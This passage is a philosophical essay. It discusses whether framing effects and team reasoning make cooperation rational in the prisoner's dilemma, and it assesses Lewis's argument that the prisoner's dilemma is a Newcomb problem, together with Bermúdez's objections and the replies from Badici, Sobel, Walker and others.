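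Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs show what each player wants *as an individual*. Team reasoning changes who is choosing as well as which outcomes count as good, and they argue that changing the values alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose Row and Column each care only about the total payoff but still reason separately. From the totals in the earlier table, both value mutual cooperation at 6, mutual defection at 4, and the other two outcomes at 3. This is similar to Hi-Lo. If Row expects Column to defect, she should defect too, so both could end up defecting even though they care only about the total. The players avoid this by asking what they should do together.

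In their commentary *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie agree with Bermúdez that framing effects can be rational, but their position is closer to Binmore's. They think a person may have two ways of valuing outcomes and no higher principle for reconciling them. Her preferences are then incomplete, so an outcome needn't have a single utility for her, and a game needn't have a single payoff table. The "I"-frame and the "we"-frame give different tables, and she may be able to resolve her conflict in a way that leaves her a table with no bad equilibrium.

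This conflicts with Bermúdez's claim that the table stays the same in both frames. His claim is easiest to accept if the numbers stand for money or some other material reward. Binmore can then agree that cooperating is sometimes rational, since people care about more than material rewards. If the numbers stand for everything a player cares about, fairness can't be an extra reason to cooperate, because the table already includes it. Bermúdez would then need Gold and Sugden's stronger idea that the group itself can be the agent.

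### What people do in experiments

David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis, which Bermúdez cites, covered 130 experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and other social dilemmas and found a mean cooperation rate of 47.4%. Gold and Sugden give a range of 40 to 50% for prisoner's dilemmas that people play once, anonymously and for money.

If we treat money as the payoff, these rates are strong evidence against the prediction that everyone will defect, but we can't infer from them why people cooperate. Some players may be reasoning as a team, while others may dislike inequality or want to return a kindness they expect from their partner. Economists have built theories around each of the last two motives without using the "we"-frame. Some players may have misunderstood the game.

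The cooperation rates are even weaker evidence about whether cooperating is rational. A popular choice can still be a mistake, and Bermúdez doesn't defend the majority answers in the disease experiment. He accepts that experiments can't straightforwardly refute a normative theory, but thinks such a theory should reflect how people really make decisions. That seems a reasonable motive for looking for a justification of cooperation, but the justification itself has to come from the arguments about fairness and team reasoning.

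Sally's average cooperation rate of 47.4% doesn't guarantee that a team reasoner should cooperate. Suppose that were the chance that a player adopts the "we"-frame. In the first illustration above, the plan to cooperate would have an expected total of about 3.95, slightly less than the 4 from mutual defection, so a circumspect team reasoner would defect. The experiments used other payoffs, so this isn't a test of Bacharach's theory, but it shows that a cooperation rate near one-half can be too low to support cooperating.

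Near the start of the book, Bermúdez discusses experiments from 1986 by Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer that bear more directly on framing. They used two kinds of social dilemma. In a commons dilemma, people decide how much to take from a shared resource, while in a public goods dilemma they decide how much to contribute. People responded differently to equivalent choices depending on whether they were framed as taking or contributing. This is evidence that the description of a dilemma can affect cooperation, but it isn't direct evidence for Bacharach's theory, which is about the "I" and "we" frames.

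Bermúdez's evidence for the role of fairness comes from the Ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Most people offer 40 to 50%, and rejections become much more common as offers get smaller. People who turn down free money probably care about fairness. The offers are harder to interpret, because a selfish person who expects others to reject low offers would also make a generous one. And someone who rejects an offer may just resent getting less than the other player, without thinking of the two of them as a team.

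Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose tested team reasoning more directly in 2007. They followed Bacharach's suggestion that team reasoners aim for outcomes Pareto-superior to the equilibria, even when those outcomes aren't equilibria. Gold reports that the outcomes they expected team reasoners to aim for also gave the players the largest total payoff, so the experiment can't distinguish players who wanted a Pareto improvement from players who wanted the largest total.

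## The structural argument: is the prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem?

A team reasoner treats the other player as a partner. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis instead treated the other player as a source of evidence, and argued that this makes each prisoner's decision a Newcomb problem. Bermúdez thinks a prisoner who saw the other player as a source of evidence would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

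### How the other prisoner becomes a predictor

Lewis picks payoffs that make the two problems look alike. Each prisoner can rat, which means taking a box containing $1,000. A prisoner who leaves the box gets no reward for doing so, but the other prisoner gets $1,000,000.

| | Other prisoner doesn't rat | Other prisoner rats |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner doesn't rat | Both get $1,000,000 | Prisoner gets $0, other gets $1,001,000 |
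| Prisoner rats | Prisoner gets $1,001,000, other gets $0 | Both get $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since ratting always pays $1,000 more, yet both are far richer if neither rats. From one prisoner's side, the situation comes down to three conditions:

1. He can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. He may also get $1,000,000, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it.
3. He gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves her $1,000.

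Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions, but its third is that the chooser gets the million if and only if the predictor expects her to leave the $1,000.

Lewis argues that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem by removing parts of the Newcomb story that he considers inessential. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. (We say that a new theory "predicts" results that scientists already had.) Nobody has to believe the prediction either, since a machine could pay out based on a process whose result would justify a prediction. One such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the chooser in the same situation and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. But for each prisoner, the easiest replica to find is the other prisoner, who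 faces the same choice.

Most people are poor replicas of each other, so a lot depends on how good the replica has to be. Let *a* be the probability that the other prisoner rats if this one does, and *b* the probability that she doesn't rat if he doesn't. Using evidential expected utility, and treating dollars as units of value:

- Not ratting: 1,000,000*b*
- Ratting: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *a*)

Not ratting has the higher expected payoff when *a* + *b* is more than 1.001. This means that the average of *a* and *b*, which Lewis calls the estimated reliability of the process, must be more than 0.5005, the same threshold as for the boxes. His general formula for the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

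The threshold is so low because the million is much bigger than the thousand. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player only 1 more than mutual defection, evidential reasoning favours cooperating only if the players are more than 83% likely to act alike. Many ordinary prisoner's dilemmas between strangers probably don't meet that threshold. Lewis accepts that evidential and causal decision theory both recommend ratting below the threshold, but he thinks we could still call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem.

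Lewis himself would take both boxes, and he would rat even if he were certain that the other prisoner would do the same as him. He claims that people who take one box because one-boxers usually get rich, and people who cooperate because similar partners usually cooperate, hold "one opinion in two guises". If he is right, Newcomb problems are much more common than they seem, because prisoner's dilemmas are common.

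Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that some prisoner's dilemmas don't fit. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, describes the kind of case Sobel had in mind. A prisoner is almost certain that he will rat and, for unrelated reasons, almost certain that the other prisoner will too. Even if he didn't rat, he would still expect her to. If he is 99% sure of each, the prisoners are about 98% likely to act alike, but *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.01, so the estimated reliability is only 0.5.

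Badici accepts the example but doesn't think it counts against Lewis, who was interested in prisoners who *reason* alike, not just prisoners who happen to act alike. That seems right about the cases Lewis cared about most. But in Sobel's example neither choice is evidence about the other, so it's hard to see how one predicts the other. If Lewis meant that every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, he needs a very broad definition of "predictive".

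### Does likeness destroy the dilemma?

Bermúdez's 2013 paper goes further than Sobel's. According to Badici, Bermúdez argues that the belief needed to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a Newcomb problem also stops it from being a prisoner's dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser knows that the million depends on a prediction of her choice. For a prisoner to know something comparable, he must be highly confident that the other prisoner is similar enough to simulate him. But then he can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they act differently, so he no longer faces a dilemma, only a choice between $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each.

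We can test this by calculating the probability of those two outcomes at different levels of reliability, assuming that *a* and *b* are equal.

| Reliability | Chance that the prisoners act differently | Expected value of not ratting | Expected value of ratting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.6 | 40% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.51 | 49% | $510,000 | $491,000 |

The objection has some force at 0.99, but at 0.6 the prisoner would be foolish to ignore the possibility that the other will act differently. Evidential reasoning still favours not ratting by $199,000. So the two decision theories conflict at much lower confidence than Bermúdez's objection assumes. He seems to accept the low threshold in later work. The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) quotes him as saying that the predictor's accuracy need only be "> 0.5005, to be precise".

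Even at 0.99, the objection may prove too much. Someone facing a 99% accurate Newcomb predictor also thinks that two of the four outcomes are very unlikely, but we still say she faces Newcomb's problem. Similarly, two players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma may each know that the other is rational and will therefore defect. They can rule out every outcome except mutual defection, but game theorists still call it a prisoner's dilemma. Bermúdez could reply that these players rule out the outcomes by reasoning about the game, while Lewis's prisoners are confident from the start. But it isn't clear why this should matter, since a game is a prisoner's dilemma because of its payoffs, which don't depend on how likely the outcomes are.

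Badici also thinks Bermúdez misreads the logic of Lewis's argument. On Bermúdez's reading, Lewis has to show that the other prisoner declines the thousand *if and only if* a separate predictive process gives the matching result, which is where the demand for close similarity comes from. Badici thinks Lewis only has to show that the million depends on *some* potentially predictive process. The other prisoner's choice is that process, so it doesn't have to match a separate one. An unreliable replica still supports a prediction, though not a very reliable one.

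This is a better reading of Lewis, who says explicitly that a poor replica will do. But a prisoner still needs some reason to treat the other's choice as evidence about his own. Badici thinks it is enough that both know they are rational and in symmetrical positions. That might not be enough if the prisoner is already convinced that rational people rat. If he then finds himself not ratting, he might conclude that he is being irrational and still expect the other prisoner to rat.

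Céspedes (2013) had already defended Lewis in a short reply, *There are replicas and replicas*, which concludes that Bermúdez's argument is unsound. The title is a phrase from the passage where Lewis points out that replicas differ in kind and reliability. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, had rejected Lewis's thesis several years before Bermúdez did.

### Parametric and strategic choice

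Mark Thomas Walker replied to the 2013 paper that Bermúdez had assumed, without argument, that the prisoner's dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. The assumption matters because Bermúdez objects that Lewis removes what makes the dilemma puzzling. If Newcomb's problem is just as puzzling, it's not obvious that anything has been lost.

Bermúdez replied in 2015 that the choice in Newcomb's problem is parametric, made against a fixed environment, while the choice in the prisoner's dilemma is strategic, made against another rational player. He concluded that any attempt to assimilate the two problems is "doomed from the start". If Lewis makes a prisoner treat his partner as a mere predictor, Lewis has replaced a strategic problem with a parametric one.

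Badici reports three reasons Bermúdez gives for denying that the predictor is a player, and disputes them all:

- **The predictor effectively knows what the chooser will do, while players in a game have to act without knowing each other's choices.** Badici replies that even a highly reliable predictor doesn't necessarily *know*. This is clearly right about a predictor who is 60% accurate.
- **The predictor doesn't really choose, because what the chooser does determines what the predictor does.** Badici replies that the predictor could have acted otherwise, and that the chooser doesn't cause the prediction. The second point is particularly strong, since if the choice did cause the prediction, even causal decision theorists could recommend taking one box.
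- **The predictor has no preferences over the outcomes.** Badici replies that a predictor must at least prefer true predictions to false ones.

The reply about preferences is the weakest. A predictor in a story might want to be right, but the usual version doesn't require this, and Lewis says that an automated process would do just as well. A machine that sends a pulse of current when its calculation gives a certain result has no preferences. Bermúdez therefore seems right that the usual Newcomb problem has only one player.

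The prisoner's dilemma is a strategic problem, but I doubt that this refutes Lewis. He was comparing the decision *each* prisoner faces with that of the person in front of the boxes. Whether the other prisoner has preferences matters to a prisoner's decision only if it changes what she should do. It would in Chicken, because the best move there depends on what the other player will do, and her preferences are a guide to that. In the prisoner's dilemma, strategic thinking makes unusually little difference. A causal decision theorist rats whatever she expects the other prisoner to do. An evidential decision theorist needs to know how strongly the two choices are correlated, but she could learn this either from a track record or by thinking about the other prisoner's motives.

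In a rejoinder, also from 2015, Walker denied that the distinction could justify rejecting Lewis's view. Badici agrees, but he accepts that whether the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem depends on what we count as the "same" problem. If a Newcomb problem must by definition involve a conflict between dominance and expected utility, some prisoner's dilemmas aren't Newcomb problems. If it only has to satisfy Lewis's three general conditions, his view is much easier to defend.

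### Do Newcomb problems really arise?

Bermúdez chose the narrower kind of definition in "Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?", his chapter in the 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*. According to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's review of the collection, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if evidential and causal decision theory lead to different choices, and then argues that in realistic cases they don't.

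Suppose a voter takes her decision to vote as evidence that people like her will also vote. This looks like a Newcomb problem, because her vote is good news about the election even though it almost certainly won't change the result. Bermúdez agrees that people face choices like this. But he thinks a voter can gather the available evidence before she decides, including evidence about her own inclinations. She then learns nothing new from voting about what other people will do, so evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same choice. Gallow notes that this argument is closely related to the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed to defend evidential decision theory.

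The same reasoning would apply to the prisoners. If a prisoner notices that he is inclined to rat, he can take this into account when he estimates what the other prisoner will do. Ratting then gives him no further evidence that the other will rat. This would give Bermúdez another way to reject Lewis's thesis, because real people do face prisoner's dilemmas.

However, with Lewis's payoffs, the prisoner's evidence has to do this job almost perfectly, because the two theories disagree whenever not ratting raises the probability of getting the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Real people don't know their own minds that well, and they often find out what they're inclined to do by doing it. The argument is more convincing for someone with perfect self-knowledge, and Spencer's review, *Newcomb's Problem*, describes Bermúdez's conclusion in those terms, as the claim that an *ideal*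 agent can't face a Newcomb problem. Spencer adds that the other contributors to the collection all argue or assume that Newcomb problems are possible.

### Could framing support taking one box?

Bermúdez's 2013 objection to Lewis doesn't need the idea of a rational framing effect, even though it is about how a prisoner sees his situation. The prisoner changes his mind only about how *likely* the outcomes are. He values each outcome as he did before, and he would still like $1,001,000 best if he could get it. Bermúdez's later work on framing does borrow the objection's distinction between parametric and strategic choice.

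He also does not seem to have extended the framing theory to Newcomb's problem. In *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, Bermúdez (2026) lists the game theory examples he discussed in *Frame It Again*, naming Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Altruist's Dilemma, but not Newcomb's problem. The discussion of the "we"-frame below is therefore an inference from his theory, not a position he has defended.

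In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who doesn't rat loses $1,000 but gives the other prisoner $1,000,000, so the two of them are $999,000 better off in total, whatever the other prisoner does. In the "we"-frame, then, a team reasoner won't rat if the group cares about its total payoff, even if she thinks the other prisoner probably will.

In Newcomb's problem, leaving the $1,000 doesn't help anybody. The problem as usually stated gives the predictor no payoffs, so there is no joint outcome for a team to rank. If we treated the chooser and the predictor as a team anyway, only the chooser's money would count, and the team's best plan would be for the predictor to expect one box and the chooser to take both. So the "we"-frame, which supports cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, doesn't support taking one box.

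Lewis doesn't mention this difference between the problems. He could fairly reply that he was comparing only evidential and causal reasoning, and that team reasoning is something else. But if Bermúdez is right that a rational prisoner can adopt the "we"-frame, then prisoners have a reason to cooperate that Newcomb choosers lack.

The answer changes if the predictor has something at stake. Suppose the predictor values being right at more than $1,000. Then the combined payoff is highest when the chooser takes one box and the predictor expects it. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, discusses versions where both parties prefer this outcome to the equilibrium in which the chooser takes both boxes and the predictor expects that. He suggests that these versions may leave room for cooperative reasoning. But the chooser would still get $1,000 more by taking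 both boxes, so taking one box would be no easier to justify than cooperating in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, also treats taking one box as a kind of cooperation. He concludes that people should take one box if the game repeats indefinitely, but both boxes if they play only once. His argument for one-boxing relies on repetition, so it doesn't apply to a single game.

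A chooser might be able to reframe the problem without thinking of a "we". Bermúdez says that someone exercising self-control may prefer Immediate Satisfaction to Longer-term Gain, but prefer Resisting Temptation to Immediate Satisfaction, even though Resisting Temptation and Longer-term Gain are the same option. Similarly, a Newcomb chooser could think of taking one box as Leaving $1,000 Behind or as Joining the Millionaires. But the second description is attractive mainly because people who take one box usually find a million dollars in it, which is the evidential argument that causal decision theorists already reject. The two sides agree about how much each outcome is worth, so redescribing the outcomes is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

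Framing might do better at explaining why people *want* to take one box. Spencer cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 40% of those who took a side were one-boxers. Susan Hurley's 1991 article, which is in the book's bibliography, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on evidential decision theory. She suggests that cooperation attracts people in the prisoner's dilemma because the players can together bring about an outcome they agree on. In Newcomb's problem, people may naturally, but wrongly, assume that they and the predictor can bring about the million together in a similar way.

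Hurley's suggestion would also explain why evidential reasoning seems much less attractive in the medical versions of the puzzle, where there is nobody to cooperate with. Hardly anyone thinks they should avoid a behaviour just to get good news about their health. Her account resembles the "we"-frame, but it doesn't make one-boxing rational, because she thinks the assumption behind it is unwarranted.
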